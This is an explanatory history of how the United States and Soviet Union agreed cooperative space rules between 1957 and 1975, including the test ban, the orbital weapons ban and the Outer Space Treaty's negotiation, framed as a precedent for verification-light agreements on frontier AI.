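# How the United States and the Soviet Union made cooperative rules for space, and what carries over to AI

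## What did the rivals agree on in space?

Between 1957 and 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union raced into space while building nuclear missiles to aim at each other. In the same years they banned nuclear explosions in space, promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, helped write four treaties on how states should behave in space, exchanged scientific data, and docked an American spacecraft with a Soviet one. Hardly any of this involved inspectors. Some of it came before relations improved, since five of the nine agreements and projects in the table below date from before the first Moon landing.

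### The space race and the missile race

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a warhead to another continent on a high arc, mostly above the atmosphere. The warhead needs a speed of around 7 kilometres a second, and a satellite in low orbit needs nearly 8, so a rocket built to launch one can generally launch the other if the payload is suitable. On 21 August 1957, the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. On 4 October, a variant of the R-7 put the first artificial satellite into orbit (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Sputnik I*).

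Sputnik was also a scientific project, launched as the Soviet entry in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a programme of research on the Earth and its surroundings. *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) puts participation at about 60,000 scientists from 67 countries. But many Americans reasoned that if the Soviet Union could launch satellites, it would soon have missiles that could reach the United States. According to the National Park Service, President Eisenhower responded by spending more on missile development. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed in December 1957, when the rocket exploded on the launch pad. The first success, Explorer, came on 31 January 1958.

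Launching a satellite was only partial evidence that a country had a working nuclear missile. A warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, and Sputnik did neither. According to The Space Review, the first generation of ICBMs were much better at launching satellites than at fighting a war. The Soyuz launcher descends directly from the R-7, and a version of the American Atlas missile also carried satellites. Every launch was therefore both a scientific event and a military signal, and a foreign government could not easily separate the two.

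Historians disagree about how frightened the American public was. The Air Force museum describes great anxiety, but Cross cites surveys that found little immediate concern and argues that Eisenhower's opponents and the press built up the alarm afterwards. The alarm certainly mattered in politics by 1960. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Sputnik, 1957*, campaigners exploited the fear of a "missile gap" in that year's presidential election, which John F. Kennedy won, although American spy planes and the first spy satellites had by then shown that the Soviet Union was behind.

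Satellites also raised a military issue, because they pass over other countries without permission. Soon after Sputnik, an official told Eisenhower that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the freedom of space. According to a NASA history, Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Both countries later built such satellites, and neither wanted foreigners to look inside them.

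The Soviet Union took most of the early firsts in space, including the first person in orbit, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. That year President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. A Soviet cosmonaut made the first spacewalk in March 1965, but an American crew carried out the first docking of two spacecraft a year later. Apollo 8 took the first people around the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 11 landed there in July 1969. After the landing decided the contest, President Nixon pursued détente, a deliberate relaxation of tension with Moscow, and the two space programmes began to talk about flying together.

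### What it means to check an agreement

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. For most of the Cold War, the dispute over verification was about inspection, meaning visits by foreign or international staff to places where a violation might occur. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three on-site inspections a year on its territory. The United States eventually lowered its minimum to seven, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, but the Soviet Union rejected that. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

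National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors a country uses to monitor another country without its help. They require no permission and reveal little to the other side about what the monitoring country has seen. But they have limits, since a radar can show that an object is in orbit but not what it contains.

A verification-light agreement has no inspectors or only weak inspection rights, so each side checks compliance by its own means or not at all. Whether such an agreement is good enough depends on what a country could gain by cheating. Under the military-significance test, monitoring is sufficient if it would detect any violation large enough to matter. In a hypothetical case where a country could hide ten forbidden weapons but would need a hundred to change the outcome of a war, the ban would pass. If a single hidden weapon could change the outcome, the ban would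 fail, even with the same sensors and secrecy.

Two kinds of orbital weapon come up repeatedly in this history. A bombardment satellite carries a nuclear weapon in orbit, ready to drop on a target on command. The fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) was a Soviet missile that entered orbit but was designed to bring its warhead down before completing one circuit of the Earth. An ordinary ICBM also crosses space on its way to the target, which the 1967 treaty does not prohibit, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

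### The agreements and projects

The table shows when each agreement was signed or adopted or, for Apollo–Soyuz, when the mission flew. "Neither" in the last column means that the agreement gave no right of inspection and did not depend on national technical means. The parties relied instead on reports, mutual interest or working side by side. The terms of the four space treaties come from the United Nations (2008) collection.

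| Date | Agreement or project | What it covered | How the parties could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 1962 | Data-exchange agreement between NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences | Weather satellites, mapping of the Earth's magnetic field, communication experiments | Neither |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | National technical means |
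| 17 October 1963 | UN General Assembly Resolution 1884 | A call on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit | National technical means |
| 27 January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | A binding ban on such weapons in orbit, and rules for the use of space and the Moon | National technical means in orbit; reciprocal visits on the Moon |
| 22 April 1968 | Rescue Agreement | Help for astronauts in distress, and the return of astronauts and space objects | Neither |
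| 29 March 1972 | Liability Convention | Compensation for damage by space objects | Neither; a commission for disputed claims |
| 24 May 1972 | US–Soviet agreement on cooperation in space | Scientific exchange and a common docking system | Neither; joint working groups |
| 14 January 1975 | Registration Convention | National registries, and reports to a UN register | Neither; reports by the launching states themselves |
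| July 1975 | Apollo–Soyuz Test Project | Docking of an American and a Soviet crewed spacecraft | Neither; joint engineering teams |

Only one entry includes inspection, and it covers the Moon and other celestial bodies, which no inspector could reach in 1967. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and vehicles there to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. The treaty has no equivalent for satellites around the Earth. For launches, Article X only requires a party to consider requests to observe the flight of its space objects, under conditions the two states must agree on.

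The rows for 1963 and 1967 both list "national technical means," but those means gave less assurance for the ban on orbiting weapons than for the test ban. Both governments accepted that their existing systems could monitor the three environments the test ban covered. According to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, the United States judged that its space tracking could detect launches and devices in orbit, and it supported Resolution 1884 on that basis. But Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, shows from declassified records that the country could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. The next section covers why Washington accepted this gap.

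The agreements also differ in who made them. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the 1962 and 1972 agreements and flew Apollo–Soyuz by themselves. Britain joined them in negotiating the test ban, which other states could then sign. The four space treaties went through the General Assembly and are open to every state; 115 states were parties to the Outer Space Treaty in June 2024. The Assembly's resolution of October 1963 was a non-binding call to governments, and the Outer Space Treaty made its ban a legal obligation a little over three years later. A second resolution, of 13 December 1963, set out general legal principles for space, many of which the treaty also adopted.

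The three later conventions filled in details that the Outer Space Treaty had left general. Under the Rescue Agreement, a state that learns of a spacecraft crew in distress must notify the launching authority and the UN Secretary-General. If the crew has landed on its territory, the state must also take all possible steps to rescue them and return them promptly. Under the Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove carelessness. For damage to another state's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. If a year of diplomacy fails to settle a claim, either side can demand a three-member commission, but its award is binding only if the parties have agreed to that in advance.

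The Registration Convention comes closest to an information-sharing regime. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) explains in *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* that the convention widened the scope of a UN register of space objects, which the General Assembly had set up in December 1961. For each object, a party must report "as soon as practicable" the launching state, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic parameters of the orbit and the object's "general function". The party chooses its own words and need not describe what is on board, so a government with a secret payload could comply without revealing much. If an unidentified object causes damage, states with tracking facilities are to help identify it as far as feasible, so in at least this situation the great powers' sensors back up the reports.

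The bilateral projects depended on contact between working scientists and engineers. After Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged letters, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoli Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences began talks in New York in March 1962. They reached the first formal agreement that June. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, cooperation stayed at a low level for the rest of the decade, and the relationship was more one of competition. The 1972 agreement went further. Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin signed it at a Moscow summit that also produced agreements on arms limitation. The *Agreement of cooperation* (1972) provided for exchanges of information and delegations over an initial five years, and one article called for the common docking system that the two crews used in 1975.

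### The usual explanations

Writers on this record tend to explain it by some combination of five conditions.

- Military marginal value is how much a weapon or capability adds to what a country can already do with the forces it has, and on this explanation the two governments gave up bombs in orbit because their missiles on the ground could already do the job.
- Shared harm means that the forbidden act would hurt the country that commits it along with its rival, as when an American nuclear test in space in July 1962, Starfish Prime, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit.
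- The ability to watch the rival means that each side could detect at least the larger violations with its own national technical means.
- A shared scientific community consists of researchers in rival countries who know each other, use the same methods and accept the same evidence, and Cross traces the one in space research back through the International Geophysical Year to the rocket societies of the 1920s.
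- Face-saving framing is wording or form that lets each government present an agreement as its own success and not as a concession; the text of Resolution 1884, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee* (1963), "welcomes" intentions that Moscow and Washington had both already expressed.

### The comparison with AI

People now return to this history because advanced artificial intelligence looks like another race between two great powers, this time mainly the United States and China, over a technology with civilian and military uses. The race centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and on the chips that supply it. As with the R-7, the same system can serve science, commerce and the armed forces, so each country can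 learn something about the other's military prospects from its new models, whether or not anyone intends this. Governments that distrust each other are again reluctant to admit inspectors, which makes agreements that don't require them attractive. One obvious difference is that private companies build most of the leading AI models, while governments ran both space programmes. Evidence is needed to judge how far the conditions that helped in space are present in AI.

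## Why did they ban bombs in orbit without inspectors?

By October 1963, neither the American Joint Chiefs of Staff nor the Soviet government wanted inspectors searching satellites for nuclear weapons. Inspectors would have been able to open American satellites as well as Soviet ones, and some American satellites carried secret cameras. As late as the summer of 1962, official American policy was that any ban on bombs in orbit needed inspection. President Kennedy dropped that condition within three months, and a year later the two governments agreed on a ban.

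### Starfish Prime

Late on 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, a Thor rocket from Johnston Island in the Pacific carried a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb to a height of about 400 kilometres, where it exploded. The test, called Starfish Prime, was meant to show what nuclear explosions in space would do to missiles, satellites and radio. On Oahu, some 1,400 kilometres away, streetlamps went out, burglar alarms rang and telephones failed (Buono 2025, *The Province of All Mankind*).

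The damage to satellites took longer. An explosion above the atmosphere releases fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. They spiral along the field lines while drifting around the planet, so a burst over one part of the Pacific soon surrounds the whole Earth with radiation. American scientists already knew this and had tested the effect in 1958 with three small secret explosions, Project Argus, because the physicist Nicholas Christofilos hoped that a belt of electrons could disable Soviet missiles in flight. Starfish Prime was hundreds of times more powerful, and according to Porteous its radiation made large parts of space inhospitable to spacecraft for five years.

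Nobody could aim such a weapon at one country's satellites. Of the six damaged satellites that Buono names, one was Soviet, one was Britain's first, and four were American, including Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched that week. The United States was also preparing to send people to the Moon, and less than a month after the test, Kennedy asked officials whether more explosions might "make a lunar journey prohibitive". He wanted to hold back any that could endanger the next American astronaut in orbit, and said the United States could hardly complain to the Russians about electrons in space while putting more there. Soviet tests also did damage at home. One explosion over Kazakhstan in October 1962 fused about 560 kilometres of overhead telephone line and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

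The shared harm from nuclear explosions in space did not persuade everyone to oppose them. The Pentagon had learned that such an explosion could disable satellites, and the Air Force used this finding to justify an anti-satellite weapon, Program 437. Scientists and foreign protesters objected, as did a president who wanted to protect his Moon programme. Soviet cosmonauts also objected, although their country had exploded nuclear weapons in space the year before.

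The Starfish Prime test helps explain why the two governments stopped testing in space, but it explains less about why they banned bombs in orbit. A bombardment satellite does no harm to other satellites while in orbit, and its bomb would explode on or near the ground. Porteous traces the 1967 ban to the lesson of Starfish Prime, but six weeks before the test Kennedy had set up the committee that considered an orbital ban, and the concern he assigned it was spy satellites.

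### The test ban and its underground exception

Pressure for a test ban came mainly from alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the air spread around the world. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace much of this alarm to an American test in 1954 that contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons.

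Those figures differ because an explosion in the air releases debris that drifts across borders, where another country can collect it. An explosion deep underground may be detectable only because it shakes the ground, as a small earthquake does. American negotiators therefore insisted that inspectors visit the site of some suspicious tremors. New American data soon suggested that explosions were even harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Those data turned out to be wrong, but by then they had hardened the American position.

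The argument came down to how many inspections to allow. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated about 60 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union and thought that between six and ten inspections would be enough to deter a significant test. By a rough calculation, if a government hid five explosions among those 60 events and inspectors chose which events to visit at random, seven inspections, the final American demand, would reach at least one explosion about 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent for three, the Soviet limit. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but four more inspections would still have made cheating riskier.

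Both sides cared about more than detecting tests. Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open up Soviet society to foreign observers, and Khrushchev feared that it would. If inspectors had come, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A misunderstanding made things worse. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, in December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he believed was an offer by the American negotiator Arthur Dean to settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present.

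Scientists looked for a technical alternative to inspections. In September 1962, Soviet and American researchers at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between scientists from rival countries, endorsed automatic seismic stations that would need no foreign staff. Khrushchev welcomed the idea, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the stations could not replace inspections because Americans knew too little about Soviet earthquakes. In April 1963, according to an official history held by the LBJ Library (2025), the United States and Britain proposed seven such stations, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

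The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. The United States had proposed this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the talks because it was developing its own bomb. When negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, so they turned to the limited ban. They finished in ten days, working from an American and British draft from August 1962. The Soviet side accepted a clause that let a country withdraw, and the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions.

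The treaty of August 1963 put few limits on either military, since both could go on developing warheads underground. Burr and Montford argue that it made underground testing routine. The Joint Chiefs had said in April that they needed tests in every environment, but they accepted the treaty on condition that the United States keep testing underground and improve its own monitoring. The first Vela satellites, built to detect explosions in space, were launched that October. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

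### A committee to protect spy satellites

Unlike a nuclear test, an unexploded bomb in orbit gives off no debris or flash for distant sensors to pick up, so the obvious way to find one was to look inside the satellite before launch. When Eisenhower proposed a ban in 1960, he asked for "appropriate verification" through the United Nations. Kennedy made the same ban part of a plan for general and complete disarmament, a goal one official called "pie-in-the-sky". In the spring of 1962, Canada's foreign minister, Howard Green, surprised the Americans by proposing a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space.

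In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (26 May 1962), Kennedy told the State Department to form a committee on talks about space. He wanted a position that would let the talks continue without restricting or exposing American spy satellites. The members included the head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran those satellites and remained secret until 1992.

The committee's work led to policies that the National Security Council recorded on 10 July, two days after Starfish Prime. According to the State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), American officials were to refuse any general requirement to declare a satellite's exact purpose, list its equipment or let foreigners inspect it before launch, except under specific disarmament agreements. They were also to keep the ban on weapons in orbit inside the plan for general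 disarmament, with inspection of every space launch. These positions ruled out an early ban, because the United States would not sign without inspection and would accept inspection only as part of a treaty that nobody expected soon.

According to Porteous, the committee also judged that existing instruments could not reliably find a small warhead, let alone one already in orbit. It advised American negotiators to make clear their "firm opposition" to a separate ban.

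Kennedy responded by asking whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every field of arms control. Buono reports that Kennedy was ready to accept the committee's advice but first wanted to know whether it had considered a ban that each side would police by its own means. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, admitted that the option had not had a "full appraisal". Kennedy ordered one and said that a simple declaration "might be in our interest" if nothing better was possible.

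Porteous presents this as Kennedy rejecting his advisers' unanimous recommendation, but the documents support only part of that account. The committee did advise against a separate ban, but Buono finds that its members disagreed, and Kennedy asked for more work before deciding. (Porteous also dates the committee to March 1962, amid Soviet propaganda about Starfish Prime, but the committee dates from May and the test from July.) By September the advice had changed. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Kennedy a memorandum with the views of the Committee of Principals, the senior officials responsible for arms control, and comments from the Joint Chiefs. On 2 October, in a *Memo to the Secretary of State* and others (1962), the White House aide Carl Kaysen announced that Kennedy had approved the memorandum's recommendations.

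The Joint Chiefs objected that the ban would hamper American military work in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret without fear of the Americans overtaking it. The CIA worried that Moscow would try to add a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy went ahead despite both objections.

### What a bomb in orbit could do

The Joint Chiefs' third argument matters only if the hidden weapon is worth having. Orbital mechanics makes that doubtful.

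A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. In that time the Earth turns through about 22 degrees, so each circuit crosses the equator some 2,500 kilometres west of the one before. The satellite comes near any given target about twice a day, once heading north and once heading south. Even then, its path may miss an equatorial target by more than 1,000 kilometres, and the bomb would need extra fuel to cover that distance. If the two passes are twelve hours apart, a commander who decides to strike at a random moment waits six hours on average. An ICBM on the ground can reach the same target in about half an hour, at any time of day.

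A government could shorten the wait by launching more satellites. To hit the target within half an hour, a satellite would have to receive its order in the half hour before a pass. Each satellite makes two passes a day, so it could meet that deadline for only one hour in 24, and a government would need about 24 evenly spaced satellites to threaten one target as constantly as one missile does. The ratio improves if the targets are scattered, because satellites out of reach of one target could threaten another. But at any moment most of the fleet would be over oceans or other countries, and nobody could repair a bomb that failed.

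Accuracy was another weakness. McNamara later acknowledged that FOBS, the Soviet missile that entered orbit for only part of a circuit, could arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ICBM, but said it was much less accurate and carried a fraction of the payload (LBJ Library, 2025). It could not reliably destroy American missiles in their silos, though it might threaten bomber bases.

American intelligence had reached a similar view of orbital weapons by 1962. Buono describes a National Intelligence Estimate, an assessment for senior officials, of the Soviet space programme. The analysts expected orbital weapons to be inferior to ICBMs in accuracy, reaction time, flexibility and vulnerability until the end of the decade, and judged that their near-term military effectiveness "would be minimal". They also warned that the Soviet Union might put a bomb in orbit as propaganda, perhaps as early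 as 1965, and that the CIA was poor at identifying Soviet military space programmes. The estimate therefore favoured a ban because cheating would gain little, although the cheating might go unnoticed.

### The case for the weapon

Many Air Force officers wanted bombardment satellites anyway. In 1958, Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt urged the Pentagon to start research on them at once. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles objected strongly and barred the Air Force from even considering them in its future plans, but the service still carried out a series of studies on orbital weapons over the following years. Supporters argued that satellites already overhead could strike within minutes, would be hard to detect and attack, and would need few people and bases on the ground. Two Air Force engineers dismissed the cost by pointing out what ancient Egypt had spent on the pyramids. In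 early 1962, *How Our Space Policy Evolved*, an article in the Air Force Association's magazine, complained that opponents had outvoted those who wanted an urgent military effort in space.

The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, argued more carefully that a weapon can add little destructive power and still make war less likely. He did not expect satellites to replace bombers, missiles or submarines. But a government planning a surprise attack has to be confident of destroying enough of its enemy's forces to escape retaliation. Bombs in orbit would be one more force to destroy, beyond the reach of the attack on the ground, and they might keep Khrushchev from being reasonably sure of success. Schelling thought that people opposed them out of "intellectual laziness", because giving them up had become a test of whether the two countries were serious about disarmament.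 He compared this with someone who resolves to quit smoking for his health and sticks to it even after learning that smoking is good for him. A journalist at the *Los Angeles Times* added that a force safe from surprise attack would give leaders time to check an alarm before firing.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that bombs in orbit would have a "multiplier effect". If one country put them there, the other would build weapons to destroy them, the first would modify its bombs to survive, and the second would update its defences. Neither could be sure of keeping up, and a country that fell behind might fear attack more than before. Both sides of the argument accepted that a few bombs in orbit would hardly change the balance of forces, but they disagreed about whether adding them would steady that balance or start a new arms race.

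On the evidence of the time, the agency had the better case. American submarines already carried missiles that would have been hard to find in a surprise attack, so bombs in orbit would have duplicated a protection the country already had. They would also have given Moscow a good reason to build anti-satellite weapons, which would have threatened the American camera satellites that Kennedy's committee was trying to protect. Schelling's argument was stronger for a country without secure submarines or silos, which in 1962 described the Soviet Union better than the United States.

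### From refusal to agreement

In a speech on 5 September 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future, but that the United States would respond if the Soviet Union did it first. On 17 October, with Kennedy's approval, an American official raised the idea of a ban with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and the Soviet ambassador. They replied that the United States would also have to remove its bases in Europe and Asia.

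Eleven months later, Gromyko offered the ban himself. The military value of a bomb in orbit had hardly changed, so its low value cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its answer. But the missile crisis, which was secretly under way when the Americans approached the Soviets, had since made arms control more urgent for both sides. The test ban had shown that an agreement without inspectors could succeed. The Soviet Union had also begun to benefit from its own spy satellites and was dropping its objections to American ones.

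One obstacle remained in September 1963, when the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev told Garthoff privately that his government had been very wary of possible demands for inspection. Garthoff made clear that the United States would not insist on it. On 19 September, Gromyko told the UN General Assembly that his government was ready "here and now" to agree to a ban. Porteous credits Garthoff's personal initiative with much of this progress, and the conversation with Usachev did settle the Soviet concern about inspection. But Mexico had already proposed a treaty against nuclear weapons in space in June, and in July Kennedy had told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test-ban talks, to explore what the Soviet leaders thought about bombs in orbit. Garthoff could reassure Usachev because Kennedy had dropped the demand for inspection the year before.

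### Why the ban began as a resolution

Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. The Americans did not, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records why. Secretary of State Dean Rusk worried that a string of small agreements would give an illusion of progress while Berlin and Vietnam remained unsettled. Kennedy wanted to avoid trouble with Congress, which might object to anything resembling a treaty or an executive agreement. A non-binding General Assembly resolution avoided that problem, and other countries could introduce it. The two governments would agree on the text beforehand and refuse amendments. Each would then make its own statement of support, and the Americans took care that the two statements would not be identical. This let both governments endorse a ban without either appearing to accept the other's terms.

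The officials also had to decide which weapons to ban. The Joint Chiefs preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because they hoped to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, for instance to shoot down missiles. Rusk replied that people would take the phrase to cover every nuclear weapon, and that if the United States could not say so plainly, it should not join. The Joint Chiefs' representative, General Hamlett, gave way.

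Nobody at the meeting asked for inspection. Foster, the director of the arms control agency, noted that the Joint Chiefs opposed inspection in this case, although a year earlier they had complained about the precedent of a ban without it. The CIA's representative said that his agency's only concern had been the threat to reconnaissance satellites, and Rusk reported that the Soviet Union now seemed to accept them.

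Wiesner explained how the United States could do without inspectors. Its sensors could count satellites but not see inside them. He expected the number in orbit to stay small, and said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared. This reasoning applied the military-significance test. One or two hidden bombs would make no difference to a country facing hundreds of missiles, and a fleet large enough to matter would be visible even if no one could tell what it carried. The argument depended on orbits being nearly empty, as they were at the time, so Wiesner opposed any exception for defensive nuclear weapons. Large numbers of permitted satellites would have removed the only available check.

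The Americans also concluded that they needed a public statement that would let them reopen the question of verification later or withdraw if necessary, according to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*. In August, Kennedy had given top priority to Program 437, the anti-satellite weapon, so the United States was preparing to destroy a bombardment satellite if one appeared.

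On 17 October 1963, a year to the day after the Soviet refusal, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation. Rusk had told his colleagues that they were starting at the bottom of a ladder of obligations and would see how far up they went. Foster thought they might come back to a treaty, and they did in 1967, with Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

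## What did the Outer Space Treaty settle, and what did it leave vague?

The Outer Space Treaty gave the 1963 resolution on orbital weapons the force of law, barred every country from claiming the Moon, and made governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It did not define "peaceful" or "weapons of mass destruction", and it did not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts on 16 June 1966, and a text was ready by 8 December, less than six months later.

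### Two drafts on one day

In February 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and according to *The Province of All Mankind*, State Department officials worried that astronauts might arrive before any agreement against territorial claims. President Johnson proposed a treaty on 7 May. Four days later Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, whose letter opens the United Nations' *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies* (1966), took a twelve-point outline to the Soviet mission. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 30 May with four similar principles.

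Both sides built on earlier agreements. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims to that continent, banned military bases and opened every station to inspection. *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Galloway, 1997) recounts that Eisenhower proposed similar rules for space in 1960, arguing that agreement would never be easier because countries had not yet acquired interests there to defend. The Soviet draft repeated much of the General Assembly's declaration of legal principles of December 1963. Goldberg later said that the two sides were in 80 per cent agreement when talks opened.

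The talks took place in a UN legal subcommittee of 28 states, which met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August and in New York in mid-September. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), written by two NASA lawyers, follows the bargaining article by article. The most obvious difference was that the American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. India, Austria, Japan, France and Mexico preferred the Soviet version, partly because several of the proposed rules would have been hard to apply on the Moon alone. The Americans gave way, and in return the Soviet delegate agreed to consider American clauses on reporting and access.

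That concession mattered for arms control because the American draft banned nuclear weapons only "on or near a celestial body", leaving bombs in Earth orbit covered only by the non-binding resolution of 1963. The treaty's binding ban on those bombs, in the first paragraph of Article IV, uses the language of the Soviet draft.

Two smaller disputes ended in similar trades. The Americans wanted a duty to report on activities in space, and the Soviet Union wanted reporting to be voluntary. They settled on a duty to report "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", close to the wording of the Antarctic Treaty. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep military equipment off the Moon, but the Americans objected that the rockets carrying astronauts had come out of military research. The Soviet side dropped the demand, and the Americans accepted the word "installations" in the list of military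 structures banned on the Moon.

### Visiting a base on the Moon

The American draft required all stations and vehicles on the Moon to be "open at all times" to other countries working there. The Soviet delegation wanted to delete "at all times", have both sides agree on the time of each visit, and allow visits only "on the basis of reciprocity". Goldberg answered that the host could then refuse a visit by not agreeing to it. But Japan and Italy, which usually sided with the Americans, shared the Soviet concern that an unexpected visitor could endanger a crew.

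Reciprocity was harder to interpret. Several delegations feared that a country could close its own bases by never asking to see anyone else's. Others wondered whether a country with one base could visit only one of a rival's five. Countries without bases might have no right to visit at all. According to Dembling and Arons, the Soviet delegation never adequately defined the term. Goldberg accepted it on the stated understanding that a country could refuse a visit from a state that had refused it one, but not merely because it had never asked to visit that state's bases.

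Article XII kept reciprocity and added a duty to give reasonable notice. Goldberg told the Senate that the notice requirement did not let the host veto a visit. He added that for the foreseeable future anyone who did something forbidden on the Moon would run a great risk of detection, so the United States lost little by accepting looser wording.

India suggested that the right of access also apply in outer space itself, since countries might one day build platforms there, but the other delegations did not take this up. A right to visit satellites would have exposed the American reconnaissance satellites that Kennedy's committee had been set up to protect. When senators asked in 1967 whether the United States could inspect other countries' satellites for nuclear weapons, they were told it could not.

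### The fight over tracking stations

A ground station can follow a spacecraft in low orbit for only a few minutes on each pass, so a space programme needs stations in many countries or ships at sea. More than 20 states were helping the United States track its flights. The Soviet Union proposed that any country hosting a station for one space power must offer the same to the others, and its delegation called this a "test of sincerity", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Demand On Space Shots*. Eleven delegations objected at once.

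Goldberg's strongest argument was that the rule would reward countries for not cooperating. A country that tracked its own flights from its own soil would owe nothing, while every country that had helped the Americans would have to help the Soviet Union too. The Soviet side offered to pay the hosts' expenses, but that did not meet the objection. On 22 September, Rusk warned the Soviet diplomats that their two countries might end up as the only signatories. The Soviet delegation refused to approve other articles until the tracking question was settled.

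The deadlock broke on 4 October, when the Soviet side accepted two American compromises and offered softer wording of its own on tracking, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*. Johnson was to meet Gromyko on 10 October, and his adviser Rostow reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that Goldberg believed Moscow wanted a good atmosphere for the meeting. Washington also had political reasons to agree. The State Department wanted to show that the United States would still ease tension despite the war in Vietnam, and it hoped the meeting would worsen the Soviet quarrel with China.

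The Soviet Union wanted equal access to tracking stations, but Article X only requires states to consider requests. By October the Soviet Union was mostly giving up a demand that the host countries would never have accepted. *The Province of All Mankind* instead describes a trade, in which the Soviet Union gave up equal access in exchange for reciprocal, pre-announced visits on the Moon. That seems too neat, because the dates in Dembling and Arons show that the Americans had accepted reciprocity by the end of the Geneva talks and offered the wording on advance notice on 12 September, while Moscow was still pressing for the stations.

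### Who answers for a company

Article VI settled an older dispute over whether private companies could operate in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a declaration that would have allowed only states to do so. This would have shut out American companies in the same year that Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which led to the private satellite company Comsat. Under the compromise in the General Assembly's declaration of December 1963, companies could operate in space, but each government would be responsible for its own companies' activities. The Soviet draft treaty of 1966 repeated this rule. The American draft had no such clause, but the United States accepted it after a small change of wording.

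The article has three parts:

- A state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out.
- A private body needs authorisation and "continuing supervision" from the appropriate state.
- When an international organisation operates in space, both the organisation and its member states that have joined the treaty are responsible for compliance.

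Under ordinary international law, a government is not automatically responsible for everything its citizens do. Article VI makes governments responsible for their citizens' activities in space. If a private satellite operator breaks the treaty, the injured country can complain directly to the operator's government, which cannot use the operator's private status as an excuse. Dembling and Arons concluded that the article requires at least some licensing and enforcement, and that it would rule out unregulated private activity even after private activity in space became common.

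The drafters did not set a standard for supervision, so each government decides how strict its licences should be. They also left it unclear how the treaty applies to international organisations. Britain proposed that such a body could declare that it accepted the treaty's obligations without becoming a party. The Soviet delegate rejected this, arguing that states could escape their duties by acting through an organisation that had not yet made its declaration. Article XIII leaves the states concerned to settle practical questions with the organisation or its members.

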